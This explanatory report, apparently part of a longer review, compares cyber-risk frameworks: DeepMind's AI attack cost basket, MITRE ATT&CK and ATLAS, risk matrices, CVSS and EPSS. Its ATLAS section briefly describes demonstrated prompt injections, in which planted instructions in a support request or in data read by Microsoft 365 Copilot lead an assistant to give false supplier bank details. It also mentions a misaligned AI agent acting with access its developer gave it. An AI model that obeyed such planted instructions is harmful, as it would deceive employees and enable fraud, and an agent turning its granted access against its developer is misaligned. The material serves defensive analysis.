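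Their example is an attack on a ship's electronic charts, with costs they estimated themselves. Delivery was a significant expense because the chart system had no network connection, so an attacker would have to get onto the bridge or bribe somebody. If the shipowner connected the system to receive updates online, much of that protection would disappear.

Eight security professionals tried an early version of the software. They agreed that it would raise awareness, and one was particularly interested in the idea that defenders could defeat a whole attack by making a single resource unavailable. Some also pointed out that, for many of the resources, defenders have no way to do this. Haga and colleagues say their own work supports the criticism that the kill chain concentrates on malware and the network's edge, and they suggest using other stages for attacks that don't fit it.

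### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Google DeepMind's researchers drew on this way of estimating costs when they applied the kill chain to AI. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out that existing tests don't help defenders decide how to respond when a model scores highly on a hacking puzzle. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as economists measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods.

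To fill the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and sorted examples by stage of the kill chain. Many of the published examples are mundane, such as looking up a target's staff, inventing company profiles or making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. The researchers also used records of major incidents and detailed break-in reconstructions by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns.

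The 12,000 cases are attempts to get help, and they don't show whether the help was useful. The study describes the dataset as the activity of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries on Gemini, Google's AI model. It can't show what unknown groups were doing or how anyone was using other companies' models.

The researchers settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over access
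- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

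These seven types overlap. The study's examples of phishing include a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot, although ransomware belongs under malware. Adding up the risk from each type would therefore count some attacks twice.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose types of attack that were common and damaging, and also ones where AI seemed likely to help attackers. This selection makes sense for deciding what to watch, but it weakens the comparison with inflation, because a basket of goods whose prices economists already expected to fall would exaggerate the fall in the cost of living.

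### Looking for the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most work and money from attackers. They chose thirteen serious attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days of work and how much money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, and a second expert reviewed or commented on every estimate.

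The researchers converted the working time into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
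| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The ranking of the stages is more reliable than the dollar figures. One attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, accounts for nearly all of the $525,000 in the third row. Without it, the average cost of that stage drops to $16,500, but its share of the total falls only to 11%, and it still ranks third. The salary used to estimate labour costs is also much higher than many attackers would expect, but a lower one would reduce the labour cost of every stage in the same proportion.

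Weaponisation and reconnaissance, the two stages that the survey most often found to be resource-intensive, are among those Engel considered out of defenders' reach. A hospital can't watch somebody prepare an attack on it, but an AI company may be able to if that person is using its model. The early part of the chain could therefore be more useful to AI developers than to the organisations under attack.

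But all thirteen attacks were selected for their exceptionally high impact, so the survey can't show where less successful attackers give up. Most attackers could fail at a stage even if attempting it takes few resources.

### Eleven out of fifty

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. In each, the model had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system or completing a similar task. The challenges came from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training.

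The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% about developing malware, 11% about gathering information and 6% about exploiting software flaws. It often made simple typing errors in commands or got stuck trying small variations on a failed idea. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

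Those scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a light, fast model even in early 2025, and the leading models have since become far better at hacking and at long tasks. Defenders can't count on an AI attacker mistyping its commands today. The cost survey is less dated because it covered the cost of attacks without AI.

Even at the time, the scores supported some conclusions better than others. Rodriguez and colleagues say that AI shows significant potential in evading detection, which fits the 40% score. They say the same of reconnaissance, but the model solved only one challenge in nine there, so the evidence for that conclusion has to come from the records of what attackers were trying to do.

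The study ranks attack stages by their cost to attackers, and skills by how well one model performed. It combines the two rankings in a heat map of where AI might cut costs. The map covers six of the seven attack types, omitting cross-site scripting. Rodriguez and colleagues had planned to calculate a "cost differential score" for each model, but the published results don't include these scores. The model worked alone in the tests, so without a comparison of people working with and without it, they can't show how much it would help an attacker.

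The study also does not estimate how many attacks to expect, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do. This makes its central argument hard to check. If AI removed almost all the effort and expense of weaponisation and serious attacks became no more common, that would be evidence against the idea that effort and expense had been holding attackers back, but somebody would have to count the attacks before and after. Rodriguez and colleagues promise to keep updating the basket, the bottlenecks and the tests as attackers and models change, but they do not name any event that would require them to do so.

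## MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS: catalogues built from reported attacks

An adversary catalogue is a maintained list of attackers' behaviours, drawn from reported incidents. Analysts who build an attack tree or a kill chain instead start by working out what an attacker would have to do. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE publishes free of charge.

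ATT&CK grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own working corporate network, which its researchers could use as a laboratory from 2010 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). One team imitated known hacking groups and another tried to detect the first, assuming that the intruders were already inside. Both teams needed a common list of what such groups do, and the researchers drew up the first one in September 2013. They measured success mainly by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" This focus on documented behaviour accounts for many of ATT&CK's strengths and most of its faults.

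MITRE published the list in May 2015, with 96 techniques sorted under nine tactics. It mainly covered Windows computers in large organisations. MITRE later added Macs, Linux, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A tactic is what an attacker wants at a given point, such as other people's passwords. A technique is a method of getting it, such as copying login details that the operating system has stored. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques, in this case by where the computer stores those details. A procedure is the particular way somebody carried out a technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, the group also known as Fancy Bear, using a scripting tool built into Windows to take passwords from a computer's memory.

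In an attack tree, the techniques under one ATT&CK tactic would be the branches of an OR node. But ATT&CK has no AND nodes to join the tactics into a plan of attack, and an attacker may skip some tactics or return to them later. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers a separate tool, Attack Flow, for connecting the steps of a particular incident.

Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK at a middle level of detail. They think the kill chain is too general to describe an attacker's individual actions, and a database of software flaws is too far removed from the circumstances in which anyone would exploit them. A technique should be general enough to recur in many attacks and specific enough for a defender to act on.

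Deciding what counts as one technique takes judgement, and Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science". Process injection, in which malicious code hides inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and defenders need particular tools to spot it. MITRE includes SQL injection, one of the seven attack types in Google DeepMind's basket, only as a detail under the broader technique of exploiting internet-facing software. In 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques because some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow.

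Any count of techniques therefore depends partly on how MITRE has divided the subject, just as the number of stages in a kill chain depends on who drew it.

### What an entry needs

Most of the evidence comes from public reports on well-funded groups like those Lockheed Martin was fighting. When MITRE records that a group used a technique, it cites a public source so that readers can check. It does not accept leaked or classified material. It considers whether the source has been reliable before, whether it shows its evidence and whether other sources agree. Analysts are supposed to record a technique only if the report states that the attackers used it or if the attack could not have happened any other way.

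MITRE is more lenient about admitting the technique itself. Strom and colleagues list four grades of evidence:

- Reported: public sources describe attackers using it.
- Reported, non-public: the technique is publicly known, but the evidence that attackers use it is private.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but little information gets out.
- Unreported: no source, public or private, shows an attacker using it.

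MITRE can still add a technique in the last grade to ATT&CK if security researchers have published it and MITRE thinks attackers are likely to adopt it. ATT&CK is therefore mainly a historical record, but it also contains some forecasts.

The claim that a certain group used a technique in a certain campaign can be disproved, since someone could re-examine the evidence and find that the original report was wrong. But the entries themselves typically begin with "Adversaries may", which is hard to refute because it claims only that something could happen at some time.

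### A North Korean group asks a chatbot for names

One entry about AI can be traced from the first report to its later revision. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published findings on five government-linked hacking groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes one of them, a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet and others call Kimsuky. The group had impersonated universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views. It had also used language models to find think tanks, government organisations and experts that focus on defence or North Korea's nuclear weapons.

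Microsoft named this behaviour "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (LLM stands for large language model). It listed nine behaviours of this kind and was working with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft had applied only five of the nine labels to the five groups and acknowledged that the list also drew on "other potential misuse of AI".

MITRE created an entry for AI on 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after Microsoft's report. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the entry's text as revised in October 2025. MITRE had filed AI under Resource Development, the tactic of assembling what an attack will need, as another thing attackers can obtain. The entry covered nearly every use they might make of it, including researching targets, writing scripts, composing deceptive messages and developing malware. According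 to MITRE's *Version History*, the next full release of the catalogue came out on 23 April 2024, so users waited about ten weeks after Microsoft's report for the entry.

By October 2025 the entry also cited reports on cloned voices and financial fraud. One of these, which MITRE had retrieved in March 2025, was an August 2019 news story about fraudsters who used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice. The entry listed only one group as an example, Contagious Interview, which appeared to have used AI to generate images and other content. The entry cited Microsoft's report but did not list Kimsuky's search for experts as an example.

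MITRE finally gave that search its own entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), on 25 March 2026. The entry is under Reconnaissance, and its Kimsuky example follows Microsoft's wording closely. Its second example is a group called APT42, which used language models to look for official email addresses and research possible business partners. The older entry still covers attackers who obtain access to AI, and another new entry, Generate Content, covers what they produce with it.

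ATT&CK gained an entry devoted to the behaviour a little over two years after the report. Anyone who tracked AI misuse by counting ATT&CK's AI entries would have seen a jump in 2026, even though this behaviour had been public since early 2024.

The new entry is more precise but does little to help the target. MITRE notes that preventive controls cannot easily stop the behaviour, because it happens outside the target's network and mostly where the target cannot see it. The AI company is better placed to stop it, and Microsoft reports that all of Emerald Sleet's accounts had been disabled.

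### Version 20

MITRE published version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. *Updates* (2026) lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions. New entries cover an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and attacks on American water utilities.

The Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the techniques added in v20. In both, the AI system belongs to the victim, so ATT&CK is starting to cover the kind of attack that ATLAS already covered.

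The overall totals changed little from version 19, which came out on 28 April. These figures, from the October notes and the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), are for the part of the catalogue that deals with the networks of companies and other organisations:

| | Version 19, April 2026 | Version 20, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
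| Hacking groups | 174 | 178 |
| Malware and other tools | 821 | 842 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 57 |

In version 19, MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so hiding from an alarm and breaking it now belong to different categories. Version 20 brings back a technique for attacking phones that MITRE had last included in version 11, so MITRE evidently reconsiders its removals too.

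MITRE revises ATT&CK on a fixed schedule, with a full release each April and October and smaller releases in between that mostly correct errors. Revision therefore doesn't require anyone to decide that an incident is serious enough, which is an advantage over company frameworks with no agreed reason to reconsider. The drawback is that a new behaviour may not appear for months, even if MITRE accepts it at once. In February 2026, MITRE set up an independent advisory council to support the catalogue's long-term integrity and sustainability (MITRE, 2026).

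The categories themselves can lag behind attacks by years. Until 2019 ATT&CK had no tactic for disrupting or destroying a victim's systems, because MITRE had concentrated on information theft. MITRE added one, called Impact, two years after the WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

### The attacks that never reach the catalogue

Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Undiscovered attacks can't become public either. The Californian researchers who studied election fraud refused to estimate probabilities for much the same reason.

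A rough comparison with Microsoft's tracking suggests that the public ATT&CK catalogue leaves out many known attackers. In February 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups and other attackers, including 160 that worked for states. Version 20 of ATT&CK, more than two and a half years later, contains 182 groups across all its parts. The totals aren't strictly comparable, since organisations disagree about where one group ends and another begins, and MITRE concentrates on the more advanced ones.

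The gaps are unlikely to be random. Strom and colleagues found much less published on attacks against Macs and Linux machines than on attacks against Windows, so for Macs and Linux MITRE sometimes accepts evidence that it can't link to a known group. Published cases of AI misuse probably also overstate the share that takes place on commercial services. Microsoft and OpenAI could study Emerald Sleet's questions because the group used a service they could monitor, but a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no such record with an AI company.

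A single entry can also depend on one source. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes an espionage operation in September 2025, in which attackers probably connected to China used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques and cites the same report for all of them, so if the report is wrong about a step in the operation, the catalogue repeats the error.

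MITRE has tried to collect evidence that companies won't publish under their own names. Through its Sightings Ecosystem, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gathers anonymous records of when and where defenders detected each technique, to find out which techniques an ordinary organisation realistically needs to defend against. A published report can establish that somebody used a technique once, but a large pool of sightings could show which techniques are common. Pooling sightings should also reduce the bias towards attacks that make a good story, though the data will still favour attacks that defenders' tools can detect, because those tools produce the sightings.

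### Coverage, frequency and harm

Many organisations judge their security by the share of ATT&CK's techniques that they can detect. They often colour in those techniques on a chart of the catalogue, and security software vendors advertise how much of the catalogue their products cover.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether ATT&CK coverage works as a measure of security. They compared the detection rules of three commercial products with a crowdsourced set, all labelled by ATT&CK technique. They also examined 37 specific threats that at least two of the products had rules for. Many techniques were impractical to implement as detection rules, so complete coverage isn't a realistic aim. Products that covered the same technique also did not consistently detect the same threats.

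MITRE largely agrees, and Strom and colleagues had already warned against using ATT&CK as a checklist. Their example is a command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to find out where they are, but support staff also run it to diagnose faulty connections, so an alarm that sounded every time would be useless. Logging the command may be enough coverage. However, attackers can get the same information in other ways, so a defender who watches only for that command has covered one procedure but may mark the whole technique as covered.

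The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges in its *Blog Posts* that high coverage can hide weak detection. Its project Summiting the Pyramid adds measures of implementation coverage and detection quality to the coloured map. These should improve the map considerably, though they still describe the defences rather than the losses an attack would cause.

A low coverage percentage can also mislead. A defender who can detect half of the 26 techniques in the Claude Code campaign has thirteen chances to notice it, and one might be enough. Success depends on whether any of those thirteen techniques stand out from ordinary work, which the percentage doesn't show.

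The number of techniques in an attack also does not indicate how dangerous it is. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis that matched AI-enabled attacks to ATT&CK and gave each attacker a risk score. The attacker in its espionage case received the maximum score of 100 but used about as many techniques as attackers rated medium risk. Anthropic attributes the difference to scaffolding, the surrounding software that let an AI agent link the stages of the attack with little human help.

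The score is Anthropic's own, and the company presumably gave weight to autonomy, which it then found decisive. But MITRE's entry for the campaign supports the point independently of the score. Only two of the 26 techniques it lists, obtaining AI and generating content with it, are specifically about AI. The others, such as scanning networks and looking for passwords in files, are things human hackers have done for years. MITRE's introductory summary mentions the minimal human involvement, but none of the techniques captures it.

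A technique's frequency is also a poor measure of risk by itself. Attackers may look up network settings in almost every intrusion but wipe a hospital's records in very few. ATT&CK doesn't rank the two or give a probability or an estimate of harm for either. Analysts who want to estimate the size of a risk have to supply those numbers themselves, as SaferAI has done in its models of AI-assisted cyberattack.

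### ATLAS and the researchers' demonstrations

ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues attacks on AI as ATT&CK catalogues attacks on computer networks, and it borrows much of ATT&CK's structure. In MITRE's data file for July 2026, for example, the Reconnaissance tactic refers to its ATT&CK equivalent, but in ATLAS the attackers are looking for information about the AI that a victim uses. They might want to obtain the victim's model or tailor an attack to it.

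The catalogue has grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a single project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. (CTID is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense.)

Some of the case studies are incidents, and others are demonstrations by researchers. In one demonstration from June 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed how an outsider could plant instructions in a support request, which an AI system inside the targeted company would then process. ATLAS labels the case, which the third-party site PromptRiskDB reproduces, an "exercise" and the technique "demonstrated". The label "realized" means that somebody has observed the technique in real attacks on AI systems, according to insidejob's *Obtain Capabilities*, another copy of ATLAS material.

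Another case study, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider", came out of a collaboration between MITRE and the security company Zenity. It describes how an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, give false information when an employee asks for a supplier's bank details. The attacker wouldn't have to break into anyone's account. Although the title sounds like a report of a real crime, the case study describes what an attacker could do and doesn't identify a company that lost money this way.

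A demonstration is good evidence that an attack can work, at least against the version and settings that the researchers tried. It may be better evidence of this than an incident report, because other researchers can repeat it. But it doesn't show that any criminal has thought of the attack, or would prefer it to a simpler fraud, such as sending a fake invoice. Researchers also choose their subjects for novelty, and those at security companies have products to promote.

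So nobody should use the number of ATLAS case studies to estimate how often attacks on AI occur. If the catalogue held ten demonstrations against office assistants and one theft from a bank, the ten would suggest that researchers find office assistants interesting, and only the theft would be evidence about thieves. The labels let readers separate demonstrations from real attacks, and the project that Cunningham and Dotter describe also added a filter for this. Anyone who copies techniques into an attack tree as branches, as MATRA did from public catalogues, should copy the labels too.

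Including demonstrations has a large benefit, because it reduces the lag found in ATT&CK and lets defenders prepare for an attack before the first victim reports it. Including them seems right for AI systems, which change so fast that a record limited to confirmed incidents would mostly describe products that companies have already replaced.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in this direction. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI, issued in a new draft in November 2026, draws largely on research literature. It can therefore include an attack as soon as somebody publishes a convincing paper on it, even if there are no victims yet, and can organise attacks by how they work. However, its coverage depends on what researchers choose to study, and an attack's inclusion does not show that it has ever happened outside a laboratory. This makes NIST's taxonomy more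 useful for finding branches missing from an attack tree, and ATT&CK more useful for identifying which branches attackers have used.

### Harmful uses of AI

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy both treat the AI system mainly as the target of attacks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed cataloguing harmful uses of AI (misuse) as well.

Part of such a catalogue now exists inside ATT&CK, in the entries on obtaining AI, questioning it and generating content with it, and in the campaigns from Mexico and Anthropic. The proposal probably didn't prompt this, since Microsoft was already working with MITRE on similar entries in February 2024. The result is also much narrower than the proposal, because ATT&CK is about breaking into computer networks and operating inside them. It covers asking a chatbot to help choose phishing targets, but not asking it how to culture a pathogen.

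The method would be hard to extend to biological weapons, even if an organisation were willing to maintain the list. ATT&CK works because there are many intrusions, victims and security companies publish reports on some of them, and defenders benefit from reading about the procedures. Biological attacks are rare, and a public list of procedures could help the next attacker more than anyone else.

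Loss of control fits the method even less well, and it has no agreed catalogue. Strom and colleagues designed ATT&CK around external adversaries who get into a network, but a misaligned AI agent may be running on its developer's own computers, with access the developer gave it.

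## Risk matrices and CVSS: ranking risks without measuring them

A hospital with a catalogue of attacks still has to work out which of its weaknesses to fix first, and whether fixing them would make it safe enough. Many organisations try to settle both with a score. They grade each risk's likelihood and severity on a grid, or look up a number from 0 to 10 for each flaw in their software. These scores often put risks in a sensible order, but they don't measure how large any risk is.

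### What an order can decide

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives the examples of school grades and finishing places in a race. The runner-up may have lost by a second or by an hour. On a cardinal scale, the distances between values are also meaningful. Weight, money and probability have a true zero as well, so one amount can be twice another.

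A security team with time to fix one flaw this week needs only an order. An order is also enough for a longer list if every job takes about the same effort. But suppose safeguard A reduces a risk more than B does, B reduces it more than C, and A costs as much as B and C together. The order doesn't show whether to buy A or the other two. It also can't show whether a risk is acceptable or a safeguard is enough, because the top risk on a list may be negligible and the best safeguard may still leave an intolerable danger. (The security researcher Cormac Herley argues that defences can't even be ranked.)

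Arithmetic on ranks is unreliable too. Analysts often number their grades and multiply them, so a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 make a risk of 6. Krisper asks what the 6 means. Suppose one risk has grades of 3 and 1, and another has 2 and 2. Their products are 3 and 4, so the second risk ranks higher. If the analyst had numbered the top grade 5 instead of 3, the grades would keep the same order, but the products would be 5 and 4, and the first risk would rank higher.

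### Cox's objections to the risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a grade or colour, usually from green for low risk to red for high. Organisations use matrices in fields as different as road building and counterterrorism. The EU's code of practice accepts a risk matrix as an estimate of AI risk, and some methods designed for AI also report risk in bands.

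The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he argued that little research had tested whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically how they can make decisions worse.

Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, likelihood and severity might each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5, and the size of a risk might be their product. A risk above the cut on both scales is rated high, and a risk above it on only one is rated medium. A risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 is therefore medium, while a risk with 0.55 for both is high. But the product is 0.43 for the medium risk and 0.30 for the high one, so a team working down the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first.

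Moving the cut would only create the same problem for other pairs. Risks with the same product lie on a curve, but cell borders are straight, so no grid can perfectly separate larger risks from smaller ones.

The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 gets a medium rating, although the product of the two is only 0.035. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 gets a low rating, although its product is 0.14. Every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly. This is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some risks of this kind.

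Krisper repeats a more concrete example from Cox's work. One leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another loses ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top grade for frequency, and the weekly leak would get the higher grade for severity. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. Very different risks can share a cell, and two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

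Cox then worked out which matrices would at least satisfy some basic rules, such as that every red risk should be larger than every green one. With three colours on a three-by-three grid, only one pattern works. Every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band is green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the rest are yellow. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules and sketches why they lead to this pattern.

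This pattern works poorly for catastrophes because any risk in the lowest likelihood band is green, however many people it would kill. Analysts can avoid this by making each band cover a tenfold range and starting the lowest one above zero. A review of oil and gas papers in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* found that most coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

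### In defence of the matrix

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's objection on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, the pattern that should cause a matrix the most trouble. Yet every infection that the matrix rated medium had a larger product of probability and severity than every infection it rated low. The researchers could reproduce Cox's reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data.

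They did confirm that a single colour can cover very different risks, since the largest risk in the green category was about a thousand times the smallest. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Cox similarly concluded that matrices should be used with caution and that the judgements behind them should be explained.

Their data also gives a reason to doubt ranking risks by the product of frequency and severity. HIV and hepatitis G both score 0.1, because HIV was ten thousand times as severe on the researchers' scale and hepatitis G was ten thousand times as common, yet many people would want to prevent HIV first. A matrix that ranks risks differently from the product may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for preventing the more severe harm. That doesn't justify the two-by-two grid's ranking, however, because it put the more severe risk second.

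Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that matrices keep workshops on track and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that the critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from how people use them. A sensible group would notice a risk of 0.45 and 0.95 sitting just below the cut and talk about it, but they would be correcting the matrix with knowledge from elsewhere, which somebody who saw only the finished chart wouldn't have. Wolters Kluwer suggests a better use of the workshop, with less time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time spent working out possible accidents and checking the controls that should prevent them.

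### How CVSS turns categories into a number

Companies learn of far more software flaws than they can fix at once. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, to help rank them. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS.

In version 3, someone answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw. Four concern how easy it is to attack, including whether the attacker can work over the internet or needs physical access to the machine. Three concern the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The last asks whether the attack can spread beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. Each answer has a number, such as 0.85 for an attack over the internet and 0.2 for one that requires physical access.

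For a flaw whose effects don't spread, the equation multiplies the four numbers for ease of attack, scales the result, and adds a figure for the damage. The worst answers to all the questions give 3.9 for ease and 5.9 for damage, or 9.8 in total. The same flaw would score 6.8 if the attacker needed physical access to the machine.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes where the equation came from. Experts sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, and FIRST's CVSS group hired mathematicians to find a formula that would reproduce the experts' judgements. The mathematicians couldn't match them exactly. The published specification doesn't explain the number assigned to each answer, or why one part of the equation has a term raised to the fifteenth power.

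Critics object that the answers are only ranked categories. Physical access is harder for an attacker than internet access, but nothing shows that the right numbers are 0.2 and 0.85, or that they belong on the same scale as the numbers for damage. One group of critics, led by Jonathan Spring, compared the method to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Spring is also one of two main authors on the 2022 study, which NIST published.

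Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but they accept it if people use the scores only for ranking. To check the ranking, they asked twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS to compare 66 types of flaw in pairs. They combined the answers by voting and found the scores closest to CVSS's own that fitted the result. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

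This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its makers' opinions. But many sets of scores would fit the same comparisons, so the study can't show that a flaw scoring 8 is twice as severe as one scoring 4. It also didn't compare the scores with what attackers do.

A heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score, the one that most people use, as a measure of "Severity, not Risk", and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* had a similar heading. In version 4.0, users can add information about current threats and their own systems, but the score is complete without it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University complained that too many organisations use base scores to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, points out that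 an unexploited flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a flaw scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

### Using evidence of attacks

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws every month, which gives the system plenty of training data.

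An EPSS score is a magnitude, so it supports calculations that a rank doesn't. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts the 30-day probability to a yearly one by assuming that the 30-day figure stays constant, which it describes as naive. On that assumption, a 5% chance over 30 days becomes about 46% over a year. People can also check EPSS scores against actual exploitation. If attackers exploited half of the flaws that EPSS scored at 10%, it would be badly calibrated.

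But EPSS measures only the likelihood of exploitation, and an exploited flaw can affect very few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten.

A simpler approach is to list the flaws that attackers have already used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps such a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), a flaw usually needs credible evidence of exploitation to be listed. The list doesn't rank its entries, and a flaw normally joins it only after somebody has been attacked.

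Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS with EPSS using later additions to KEV. They assumed a team could examine only 5% of new flaws, reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication, and took the top 5% by each system. They then counted how many flaws on each list were added to KEV in the next 180 days.

| | Flaws published March–December 2025 | Flaws published January–March 2026 |
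|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later joined KEV | 40 | 11 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On both lists | 2 | 2 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

Picking 5% of the 2025 flaws at random would have caught about two of the 40, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. Both still missed more than half of the 40. The 2026 results are too close to tell which did better.

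CVSS's main problem was that it gave many flaws the same score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, and the researchers had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places with these, taking the oldest first. Even the best possible choice among them would have caught only nine of the 40. In 2026, CVSS could have caught between one and five, depending on which tied flaws were chosen.

The test has limits. It left out flaws added to KEV within the first 30 days, which probably include many that attackers exploited soonest. KEV dates show when the agency listed a flaw, not when attacks began. The study also used the previous version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version for June 2026 and claimed a 23% improvement, though the company helped create EPSS.

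An earlier study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), was more critical of EPSS. It found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in KEV had scored above 0.5 on EPSS at any time before they were added, and that 22.4% had no score at all before known exploitation. It concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

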